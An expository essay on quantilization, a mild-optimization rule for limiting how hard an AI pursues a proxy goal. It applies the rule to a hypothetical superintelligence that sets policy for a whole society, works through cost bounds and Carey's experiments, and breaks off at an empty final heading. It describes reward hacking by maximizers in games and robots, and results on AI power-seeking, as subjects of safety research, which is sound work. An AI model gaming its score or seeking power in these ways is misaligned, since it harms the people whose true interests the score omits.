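# Choosing a base distribution for a cautious AI that sets policy for a whole society

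## Quantilization and the idea of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer is a decision rule that limits how hard an artificial intelligence (AI) pursues its goal. It starts from a probability distribution over options, one that people already trust, discards all but the best-scoring fraction of it, and picks from that fraction at random. An optimizer, by contrast, searches for the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in 2015 for AI systems powerful enough that a badly stated goal could do serious damage. Its protection depends heavily on the starting distribution, and there is no obvious candidate for a system that sets public policy for a whole civilization.

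### Why maximizing is risky in this position

Such a system would be a superintelligence, which *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines as general artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities. The paper describes a future in which cheap machines could do almost all human work, including research, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude.

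An AI that sets policy needs a goal, and in practice that goal is a proxy score, which is measurable but only approximates what people want. For example, the AI might score a ten-year national food programme by reported agricultural output. Reported output usually correlates with people having enough to eat, but it doesn't measure how much grain farmers keep for themselves, the state of the soil after ten years, or whether local officials report honestly.

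*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizing system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the outcome may be very bad. In the food programme, a maximizer would sacrifice any amount of soil or honesty for one more reported tonne, since neither counts in its score. Greater intelligence can make the problem worse, because a more intelligent system finds more of these trade-offs.

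Human institutions make such errors too, but other people can often catch them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can hand powers to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor those bodies, judge their performance and take the powers back. With a superintelligent authority, this relation could reverse, because the authority would understand the people who appointed it far better than they understood it. Rost adds that a single higher authority would reduce the redundancy and the room for experiment that many separate governments provide. In the food programme, a flawed score would then do harm everywhere at once, and people would have no neighbouring country with a different policy for comparison when trying to find out what went wrong.

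### Mild optimization and satisficing

Researchers call the general remedy mild optimization. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that tries just hard enough to achieve its goal fairly well, with fairly high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. They observed that many AI systems were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder. Game designers produce the same effect on purpose by limiting how far ahead a chess program searches, so that human players have a chance. Extending this to much more capable systems is harder, partly because it was unclear how to measure optimization.

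Satisficing is an older idea from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, who introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956. A satisficer considers options until it finds one that meets a threshold. Simon was describing how people and organizations decide when they lack the information or time to find the best option. In 2014 Bostrom suggested building AI systems that satisfice, but acknowledged a flaw, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with paper clips. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as is physically possible. It would accept that plan, because the threshold excludes poor options but not extreme ones.

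MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's article, calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) also classes it as a form of satisficing, and develops an alternative in which the system tries to keep its expected total within a chosen interval. Quantilization adds control over the odds to Simon's idea of satisficing. If the AI had to find any food programme above a certain level of reported output, its choice could depend on which acceptable programme it thought of first. With a quantilizer, the trusted distribution determines the odds of choosing each acceptable programme.

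A standard objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to meet its threshold, since maximizing is a very effective way to do so. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will seldom do this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very improbable under the trusted distribution.

### The rule, step by step

Taylor's first post on the subject appeared on 28 September 2015, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page on a forum where much of the later discussion took place. The full article followed at a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. The rule has four steps:

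1. List the possible actions and give each one its probability under the trusted distribution. This is the base distribution, written γ.
2. Rank the actions by proxy score.
3. Working down from the top of the ranking, keep actions until their combined probability reaches a chosen fraction q, and discard the rest. If the last action would overshoot q, keep only as much of its probability as is needed.
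4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the probability that step 3 left it.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the result as a formula. Each action above the cut-off has probability γ(a)/q, the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. With q = 1, the rule imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under γ.

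Suppose the ten-year food programme could take five forms, with base probabilities of 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2 per cent. The proxy score, reported output, rises from the first form to the fifth. The table gives the chance that a quantilizer picks each form.

| Programme, in rising order of score | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.02 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
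| 1. No change | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Cheaper fertilizer | 30% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Roads and grain stores | 20% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Guaranteed prices | 8% | 16% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 5. Output quotas with penalties | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

At q = 0.1, the top tenth of the distribution consists of the fourth programme, with 8 per cent, and the fifth, with 2 per cent. Dividing each by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities of choosing them, 80 and 20 per cent.

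Now suppose that the fifth programme causes a famine. Officials who fear the penalties report harvests that do not exist, the state collects grain based on those reports, and people in the countryside starve while the score rises. A maximizer would choose this programme every time. An imitator would choose it 2 per cent of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it 20 per cent of the time, a tenfold increase. Carey proves that quantilization cannot raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm that the proxy score leaves out is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution.

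A one-in-five chance of famine is unacceptable, and the base distribution is at least as much at fault as the selection rule. If γ had given the quota programme a probability of 0.02 per cent, the same quantilizer would have chosen it 0.2 per cent of the time. The selection rule has no information of its own about famines, so it can only multiply, up to a limit, the probability that γ already gives to dangerous policies.

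### What makes a distribution worth trusting

Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human would be to perform them. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the score steers the system towards good outcomes and γ steers it towards safer and more predictable ways of reaching them. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI tasked with reducing cancer could lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, so that people die of that first. An imperfect score might rank this plan very highly, but hardly any human would attempt it, so it has a tiny probability under γ and a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it.

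The reasoning depends on harmful plans being unusual. That is plausible for a medical researcher, whose colleagues do not spread other diseases. It is less plausible for governments, which have harmed their own populations often enough that some harmful programmes may not be unusual.

Taylor and colleagues regard the choice of distribution as the main problem with quantilizers, because the distribution has to meet two conditions. A random action from the top 1 per cent should be likely to solve the task, and a random action from the whole distribution should be safe. These conditions tend to conflict. A distribution that contains only cautious food programmes may be very safe but have nothing in its top 1 per cent that would feed everyone. Adding bolder programmes makes it more likely that one would, but some of them will be disastrous.

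### Sampling in practice

Nobody could list every possible food programme with its probability, so a workable version uses a generative model, a system trained on examples that produces new ones like them. The operator uses the model to generate, say, 1,000 draft programmes, scores each draft, and picks one at random from the best 100. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the five-programme example, about 20 of the 1,000 drafts would be the quota programme and about 80 would be guaranteed prices, so the odds are close to those in the table.

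A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, draws N options and takes the one with the highest score. With N = 10, the quota programme is chosen if it appears at least once in the ten draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The probability rises to 64 per cent at N = 50 and 87 per cent at N = 100. Best-of-N cannot multiply an option's probability by more than N, so N roughly corresponds to 1/q in quantilization.

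Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, proposes prompting a language model trained on human writing to answer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but he is not enthusiastic about the result. A single sample is about as safe and capable as a human. Taking the best of many samples yields stronger plans, but the model assigns these plans lower probability, so they lie further from the behaviour that made the distribution trustworthy. He warns that in some very unlikely samples the model may be imitating a deceptive AI instead of a human. The method also takes a lot of work for the improvement it brings, since all the discarded drafts have to be generated and scored. One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a generative model, not to make generative models safer, and only in cases where the training distribution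 is in fact safe and mild filtering is enough.

According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N can be exploited when the learned score is accurate only on typical samples, because searching for the highest score leads to atypical ones. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured the effect of scoring errors in simulated robots. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted and scored the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. With an accurate simulator, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 per cent. When the researchers added errors to the simulator, the same increase brought safe completion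 only to 47.0 per cent and violations only to 9.1 per cent.

So selection still helped on average, but most of the gain in safety disappeared. On some tasks, safety got much worse. In one that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 40 to 80 per cent of runs as the number of candidates went from 5 to 50, although the robot finished the task every time. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they show the effect strongly, and each rests on only ten runs per setting. More generally, larger numbers of candidates led the robot to choose more actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe, and no filter that relies on the same predictions can remove those actions.

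They also tried a softer rule that picks at random among the candidates, favouring those with higher scores. This resembles how a quantilizer samples, but with different weights. For one type of simulator error, the rule raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. For another, the improvement was small, and no single setting worked best throughout.

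### From single tasks to a society

Published work on quantilization mostly concerns single tasks of this sort. Carey tested it on a driving game, a simulated hopping robot and video pinball. In each, a system that maximized the proxy score cheated. The pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely and collect points. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, they did clearly better only for the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. The base distributions came from between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts at the same game, and no comparable record exists of attempts at governing the same civilization.

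Work that applies quantilization to a whole society is hard to find. LessWrong lists about twenty posts on quantilization and related designs, some of which extend the mathematics to sequences of decisions, but none of their titles mentions a government or a society. The page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In political theory, Rost finds no established literature that directly addresses a limited governing role for a superintelligence. Applying quantilization to a whole society therefore means reasoning from the general mathematics and from experiments on much smaller problems.

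Three candidates for the base distribution stand out. One based on the record of past institutions would make a programme more probable the more often societies have adopted similar ones. An imitator, a learned model that predicts what a human government would do, could also generate programmes that no government has tried. A distribution based on the status quo would put most of the probability on present policy and small changes to it.

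## What the safety guarantee requires of the distribution

The safety case for quantilizers rests on the cost bound, which limits expected hidden cost (harm that the proxy score leaves out) to at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. The proof is short and shows how much of the protection has to come from the base distribution.

### Deriving the cost bound

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses an action a, whose base probability is γ(a). By definition, Q(a) is γ(a)/q above the cut-off and zero below it. The remainder that goes to the action at the cut-off cannot exceed γ(a)/q, because keeping the whole of that action would bring the total to q or more. So for every action:

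Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the bound, where E stands for an average weighted by probability:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

The only assumption about hidden cost in this proof is that it is never negative. Nobody has to know which programmes do hidden harm, or how, so the people who write the score don't have to foresee its faults. They do need an upper limit on E_γ[c], the expected hidden cost of drawing a programme directly from the base distribution. The selection rule does not affect E_γ[c].

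Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same guarantee. If a rule gave some programme a probability above γ(a)/q, and all the hidden cost lay in that programme, the rule's expected cost would exceed 1/q times the base distribution's. A rule that keeps the bound for every pattern of hidden cost must therefore give no programme more than γ(a)/q. Quantilization achieves the highest expected score under that cap by giving the best-scoring programme as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

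Many other ways of combining imitation with optimization have no such guarantee. Carey considers rules that add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the proxy score, then take the action with the highest total. If actions vary continuously, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so always choosing one multiplies its probability without limit, and the hidden harm could be arbitrarily large. A national budget comes close to this case because it consists of thousands of sums that can each take almost any value. The guarantee also fails for any rule that sometimes chooses a programme to which the base distribution gives no probability, because the distribution provides no evidence about what that programme would do.

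### The bound in numbers

Suppose that 0.2 per cent of the programmes in the base distribution are catastrophic in a way the score does not reflect. If the hidden cost is 1 for these programmes and 0 for the rest, the expected hidden cost equals the probability of catastrophe. The table shows the highest probability of catastrophe the bound allows for this share and for shares ten times smaller and larger.

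| Catastrophic share of the base distribution | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 2% | 4% | 20% | no limit | no limit |

With a share of 0.2 per cent, the bound is 2 per cent at q = 0.1 and 20 per cent at q = 0.01. At q = 0.002 the bound reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything.

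The same arithmetic gives the lowest q a society can choose for a given limit on risk. If it accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it cannot set q below 0.2, which means drawing from the best fifth of the distribution. If it accepts only 0.1 per cent, no value of q meets the limit, because even pure imitation carries a risk of 0.2 per cent. For real national programmes, the catastrophic share has to be estimated, and history offers some evidence.

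The risk reaches the limit in the table only if every catastrophic programme scores in the top fraction q, which is the top tenth when q = 0.1. If catastrophe were unrelated to score, only a tenth of the catastrophic programmes would be in the top tenth, and the quantilizer's risk would be 0.2 per cent, the same as the base distribution's. If they all scored below the top tenth, the risk would be zero. At q = 0.002, the worst case is that the catastrophic programmes are exactly the top 0.2 per cent, so the quantilizer always picks one. Carey's proof that the bound cannot be tightened uses the same construction and puts the loss on the action whose probability the rule has raised most.

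Something near the worst case can happen without ill will. In the food example, the false harvest reports that caused the famine also raised the score, so the catastrophic programme ranked at the top. If failure lowers the score instead, as when a neglected epidemic cuts output, selecting for high scores removes some of the danger.

The bound also applies to an average, which matters when catastrophes differ in size. If one programme in 500 would kill ten million people and the rest nobody, a draw from the base distribution has an expected toll of 20,000 deaths, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to 200,000. The base distribution's expected toll is hard to estimate from examples when hidden cost has a heavy tail, meaning that rare extreme values dominate the average. A sample of 200 programmes would probably contain no catastrophe, and an analyst might conclude that the expected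 toll was zero.

### When the demonstrators share the score's blind spots

Carey recast the question in 2019 as what he called a robust reward problem. The problem consists of a set of actions, a proxy score, a distribution of human demonstrations, and a set of possible hidden values. The hidden value of an action is everything people care about that the score omits. It is negative when the action does hidden harm and positive when it does hidden good. True performance is the score plus the hidden value. The task is to find the rule with the best guaranteed performance, meaning its performance in the worst case that the demonstrations leave open.

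Without some restriction on the hidden values, the worst case would be unlimited. Carey therefore requires the demonstrations to be k-adequate, meaning that hidden value, averaged over the demonstrated actions, must be at least −k. A small k means that the demonstrators seldom make the mistakes that the score fails to penalize. A good teacher can leave things out of the instructions if the demonstrations supply them. For example, a trainee surgeon learns not to leave instruments inside the patient by watching competent operations, without being told.

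It is doubtful that governments are k-adequate teachers for any reassuring k. A score based on reported output does not measure whether the reports are honest. If the officials whose conduct makes up the base distribution also inflate their figures, the demonstrations are worst on the very thing the score omits. Some overlap between what governments do badly and what the score omits is likely, because governments largely choose which statistics to collect. A state that does not measure soil loss, for example, will probably do little to prevent it, so soil protection will be missing from both the score and the demonstrations.

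If hidden value is never positive, a quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected score minus k/q. In this example, the five food programmes have scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, which are percentage gains in reported output, and their base probabilities are still 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2 per cent. The table shows guaranteed performance for several values of k, measured in the same units as the scores.

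| Average hidden loss in the base distribution (k) | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.6 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 20.7 | 22.0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 12.0 | −60.0 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.3 | −18.0 | −210.0 |
| 12 | −1.8 | −3.0 | −16.0 | −88.0 | −560.0 |

With no hidden loss, the best choice is the highest-scoring programme in the base distribution. With a loss of 1, the best guarantee is at q = 0.1, with a loss of 2 it is at q = 0.3, and with a loss of 5 it is at q = 0.6. With a loss of 12, imitation gives the best guarantee of the five settings, but no setting guarantees a positive result. Taylor's January 2016 version of the problem allows for this by giving the AI the option of not acting. In that version, the score estimates true value and is accurate on average over the base distribution,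 and the AI acts only if some quantilizer has a guaranteed value above zero.

A modest error about k can turn a good setting of q into a very bad one. Someone who believed k was 1 would choose q = 0.1 and expect at least 22 points, but if k were really 5, the same choice could lose 18.

### Ceilings and floors on hidden value

The results so far assume that hidden value is never positive. Carey finds that the effect of relaxing this assumption depends on whether hidden value has a ceiling, a floor, or neither.

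Quantilization still has the best guarantee when hidden value has a ceiling. Suppose no programme can be more than b points better than its score. Then b minus a programme's hidden value is a cost that is never negative and averages at most b + k under the base distribution, so the cost bound applies to it. The quantilizer's expected hidden value is therefore at least −k/q − b(1 − q)/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the guarantee allows an expected hidden loss of 10 if the ceiling is zero and 19 if it is 1. A higher ceiling weakens the guarantee because good surprises in the base distribution can offset bad ones when k is calculated, and the quantilizer may then drop the good programmes and keep the bad.

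If hidden value has a floor but no ceiling, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating. A maximizer can lose no more than the floor allows, so it may as well take the highest score available. An imitator's hidden loss is at most k on average. Any other rule's worst-case performance is a weighted average of these two guarantees, so it cannot beat the better of them. A programme of small research grants might fit this case, since each grant can waste only its own budget but could lead to something of great value.

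If hidden value has neither a ceiling nor a floor, only imitating the base distribution keeps any guarantee. Suppose the base distribution gives 10 per cent to a vaccine research programme that would prevent a pandemic, with a low score and a hidden value of +1,000. It also gives 10 per cent to an irrigation scheme that would eventually poison the groundwater, with a high score and a hidden value of −1,000. The other programmes have no hidden value. The average hidden value is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate, with k = 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 drops the vaccine research and doubles the chance of the irrigation scheme to 20 per cent, for an expected hidden value of −200. Replacing 1,000 with a million makes it −200,000, and k is still zero. Any rule that departs from the base distribution can fail in the same way, because it must choose some action more often than the demonstrators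 did and another less often.

### Which case fits decisions about a society

Government statistics miss some of the good that governments do, as well as some of the harm. Reported output leaves out avoided wars, diseases that never spread, and institutions that people will rely on a century later. National policy therefore seems closest to the case with neither a ceiling nor a floor, where quantilization does not guarantee overall performance.

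Harm to a society does have a floor, since a society has a finite number of people, but a floor set at the society's destruction is of little use. A maximizer's guarantee would be its score minus the value of everything the society has, and imitation would have a much better guarantee.

Carey argued similarly in February 2019 that the actions of people or AI systems can in general bring astronomical benefits or harms, so it is unrealistic to assume a floor on hidden value. For a fully general, autonomous task, he preferred the model with no limits in either direction. He found it consoling that imitation is safe in theory, because AI developers could then work on systems that reproduce human reasoning, for example by emulating brains or by splitting hard questions into many small ones. But such systems basically speed up human thinking without improving its quality.

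For narrower tasks, he thought a ceiling on hidden value might be a reasonable model if four conditions held. Doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor must be enough. Everything important must appear in either the score or the demonstrations. The AI must not make huge unseen benefits rarer. Finally, the score must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation. He considered it an open question whether any important real task meets these conditions. Setting policy for a civilization looks like a poor candidate, above all because the AI would have to preserve unseen benefits.

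The cost bound still holds in this case, because it covers only harm. Taylor suggested defining an action's hidden cost as how much worse the action leaves things than doing nothing would, or zero if it leaves them no worse. In the example with the vaccine and the irrigation scheme, this definition gives the base distribution an expected cost of 100 and the quantilizer 200, the most the bound allows at q = 0.5. The definition doesn't count the expected benefit of 100 that was lost with the vaccine research. Taylor noticed this problem in 2015 and connected it with butterfly effects. Most ordinary actions might turn out to be either very good or very bad in the long run, cancelling out on average, and a quantilizer might keep the bad ones without the good. MIRI also lists this as a situation in which quantilizers behave poorly.

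If someone can estimate the harm in the base distribution, they could guarantee a limit on the harm that a quantilizer for a whole society adds, but even then no one could promise that people would be better off than under imitation.

### Carey's experiments

Carey used three test games, each with a true objective and a proxy score that differed from it. Using the small neural networks common in 2019, he compared a reinforcement learning system trained to maximize the proxy, an imitator trained on human play, and quantilizers trained only on the human games with proxy scores in the top fraction q.

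- Mountain Car has a car in a valley between two hills. The true objective is to reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. Carey played the 901 demonstration games himself.
- Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should stay upright and move forward. The proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. Carey and a student volunteer produced 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours.
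- Video Pinball used the ordinary game score as the proxy, while the true objective subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The 380 demonstrations came from an existing collection of human play.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers even in the two games where the theory gave no guarantee. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only with strong selection, as values of q above 0.01 brought no substantial gain.

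The pattern does not match the theory well. Quantilization should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only game where hidden value had a ceiling (a player can do no better than avoid the trick entirely). Hopper had no such ceiling, and a simpler explanation for quantilization's success there is that human players who leaned forward also tended to perform well, so selecting for the proxy also selected better games.

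Carey points to two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The system has only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the behaviour it copies. Both errors grow as q shrinks. The top 1 per cent is about 38 games in Hopper and nine in Mountain Car, but only about four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for learning a game. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not consistently raise even the proxy score, so the experiment barely tested what happens under strong selection.

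The same difficulty would be more severe for a society, because even a large record of 1,000 comparable national programmes would have only ten in its top 1 per cent. The experiments are stronger evidence that maximizing a bad proxy is dangerous than that quantilizing is better than imitation.

### Why a uniform distribution is not a safe default

Someone who distrusts governments might avoid human examples and give every option the same probability. This discards the information that made the base distribution protective, even though it looks neutral. If each of the five food programmes has a base probability of 20 per cent, the probability of output quotas rises from 2 to 20 per cent. Any quantilizer with q = 0.2 or less would then always choose the quotas, which lead to famine.

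The result also depends on how the list is drawn up. Splitting the quota programme into ten variants with slightly different penalties would give it 10 of the 14 entries and a base probability of 71 per cent.

A uniform distribution over outcomes, such as possible states of the country in fifty years, has a further problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies decision rules that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their goal. In an example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each is a possible goal. A maximizer goes right under four of the six goals, because two of the three outcomes lie that way.

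Earlier work by Turner and others established this tendency for maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it holds for many less ambitious rules, including satisficing, taking the best of a few random draws, and quantilizing from a uniform distribution over outcomes. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses the best outcome with probability two-thirds and the second best with probability one-third. Like the maximizer, it is more likely to go right than left under four of the six goals. At q = 1 its choice does not depend on the goal, and it still goes right two times out of three. In general, if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many versions of the goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

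Having power keeps options open, just as staying alive does. A government that answers to no court or electorate can bring about more possible futures than one that does. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 possible futures can be reached only by such a government. A uniform distribution would give them a combined probability of 90 per cent before any selection. If the loss of courts and elections is a hidden cost, the cost bound rules nothing out once q falls to 0.9. Lowering q could reduce the risk only if the score happened to favour the other 100 futures.

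A uniform distribution over small actions differs from one over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. The political equivalent of random steering would be to generate laws from random strings of letters. Hardly any would mean anything, so this distribution might do little harm, but it would give almost no probability to useful policies. Finding a workable law would require a q so small that the factor 1/q would make the bound worthless.

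The theorem counts goals, but people may be more likely to give an AI some goals than others. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and that the results are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests. Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that power may help with many goals without an agent being likely to pursue it to the point of catastrophe, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help most people achieve their aims, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad concentrates on the earlier theorem about maximizers but expects many of the objections to apply to its extensions.

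This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast of what AI systems will want. It is less of a defence for the uniform distribution, because a quantilizer that draws from one needs no desire for power. Outcomes that depend on power get most of the probability because there are so many of them, and a scruple like the one about robbing banks would help only if it were part of the score. Thorstad's point about degree still applies. In Pac-Man, "power" only means staying alive, and a government also keeps its options open by staying solvent or maintaining its roads. The mathematics does not establish what share of the larger set is dangerous.

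A distribution based on human conduct can distinguish maintaining roads from abolishing courts, because people do the first far more often. MIRI gives this as a reason to expect less resource-grabbing from a quantilizer whose base distribution makes such behaviour very unlikely.

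## How strongly to select when good policies are rare

A base distribution that reflects human conduct gives fairly low probability to coups and man-made famines, but it may also give low probability to the best programmes. Coverage is the probability that the base distribution gives to the programmes one would want chosen. When coverage is poor, a quantilizer has to select very strongly to find those programmes, which loosens the bound on expected harm.

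### What poor coverage costs

Suppose one food programme would end hunger for good, has the highest score, and has a base probability of one in a million. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer picks it on average once in 10,000 draws. To pick it every time, q has to be one in a million. That setting can also multiply the probability of a catastrophic programme by a million. The risk is then guaranteed to be at most 1 per cent only if catastrophic programmes have a combined base probability of no more than one in a hundred million.

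If the wanted programme has base probability p and the catastrophic ones have total probability K, the quantilizer picks the wanted programme with probability at most p/q and a catastrophic one with probability at most K/q. Changing q does not improve this trade-off, because the ratio of the second bound to the first is always K/p. A society that wants near-certain success at 1 per cent risk needs a base distribution in which the wanted programme is a hundred times as likely as all the catastrophic ones together. Nobody could check that by counting cases, because no record of government has a hundred million entries.

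Sampling also takes a lot of computation. A generative model would have to write about three million national programmes to have a 95 per cent chance of producing the wanted one at least once, and the AI would have to score them all.

If the base distribution gives a policy a probability of exactly zero, no amount of sampling will produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about best-of-N sampling, which can only return what the base model produces, and it applies equally to a quantilizer. In 1880, a distribution limited to what national governments had already done would have excluded compulsory national health insurance, which Germany introduced in 1883. The same limit also excludes disastrous policies that no government has tried. An imitator will seldom give an untried institution a probability of exactly zero, but it has no past cases from which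 to estimate that probability.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that poor coverage is a problem for every method that samples from a base distribution and selects by an imperfect score. They measure coverage with a coefficient C, the ratio of an option's probability under an ideal rule to its base probability, averaged over the ideal rule's choices. If the ideal rule always picks a programme with a base probability of one in a million, C is a million. Every selection method has some case where its result falls short of the ideal by at least ¼√(C × ε²), where ε² is the mean squared error of the score across the base distribution. When C is a million, that minimum is 250ε, so guaranteeing a shortfall below 10 points would require a typical error (ε) below 0.04 points.

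Rare programmes hardly affect a score's average error. A score could be wrong by 1,000ε about a one-in-a-million programme, and this would add only ε² to the mean squared error. The score could therefore do well in every ordinary test and still be badly wrong about the one programme that matters.

### Where the cut-off falls

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated the choice of q with a plot of score against hidden cost. In the favourable case, most options form a large cluster with modest scores and low costs. A thinner tail has higher scores and still low costs, and a very thin tail beyond it has the highest scores and enormous costs. If q is too large, the quantilizer draws mostly from the cluster and the results are mediocre. If q is too small, only the costly options are left. In the unfavourable case, high scores always come with high costs, and no value of q works because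 the score itself is a bad measure.

The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers. A programme's true value is its score minus any hidden harm. In the favourable case, 90 per cent of programmes score 10 and 9.9 per cent score 30, all without hidden harm, while the remaining 0.1 per cent score 40 but have a hidden harm of 500. In the unfavourable case, 90 per cent score 10 without hidden harm, and 10 per cent score 40 with a hidden harm of 50.

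| q | Chance of a ruinous programme, favourable case | Expected true value, favourable case | Expected true value, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 11.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 13.0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 25.1 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −19 | −10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −460 | −10 |

In the favourable case, q = 0.1 gives more than twice the value of imitation, but q = 0.01 is much worse than imitation. In both cases the average score never falls as q shrinks, so someone who saw only the scores could not find the best q or tell the two cases apart.

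Armstrong considered a variant that picks at random among all options scoring within a given percentage of the maximum. This variant is less likely to give mediocre results but more likely to leave only harmful options. He also suggested making the goal easy to reach, such as giving an AI full marks for one paper clip and nothing for any more, with metal and simple tools close at hand. People can see that a safe plan exists, and there are probably many similar ones, so a random choice among the top scorers should usually be safe. A national equivalent might be a goal of storing a year's supply of grain, with no credit for storing more. But this works only when people already know a safe way to reach the target, and they would probably most want a superintelligence for problems where they don't know one.

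### Selection counted in bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they are just weak optimizers. According to this argument, a quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer that can only use plans describable in log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 20 bits at q = one in a million.

The argument assumes that the base distribution consists of plans written like random computer code, so an n-bit plan has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit plan is therefore common enough that a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well. Conversely, a short program can generate a numbered list of random plans. Roughly one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so the first such plan has a number about n bits long. The optimizer can specify that plan with its number and the program, which adds only a fixed number of bits. The objector concluded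 that quantilization amounts to restricting an AI's output, an approach MIRI had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

The usual reply is that the arithmetic is right, but the bits only select an entry from a list, so the danger depends on what is on the list. Suppose people steer a robot with a joystick to make coffee, and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25, trained on their attempts, is equivalent to a superintelligence with two bits of choice over which human-like attempt to make. It would make coffee more reliably than the people do and could do little else. Two bits of choice among human attempts are much safer than 20 bits of arbitrary code, which might be enough to start a dangerous program.

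The reply seems right, and it is consistent with the mathematics of power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution. They conjecture that it extends to distributions in which every outcome in the larger set is at least as probable as every outcome in the smaller one. A distribution that makes seizures of power rare would not meet that condition.

Counting bits is still useful because each extra bit of selection halves q and doubles the cost bound. Twenty bits give the score about as much influence as settling 20 yes-or-no questions on which governments would otherwise split evenly.

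### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

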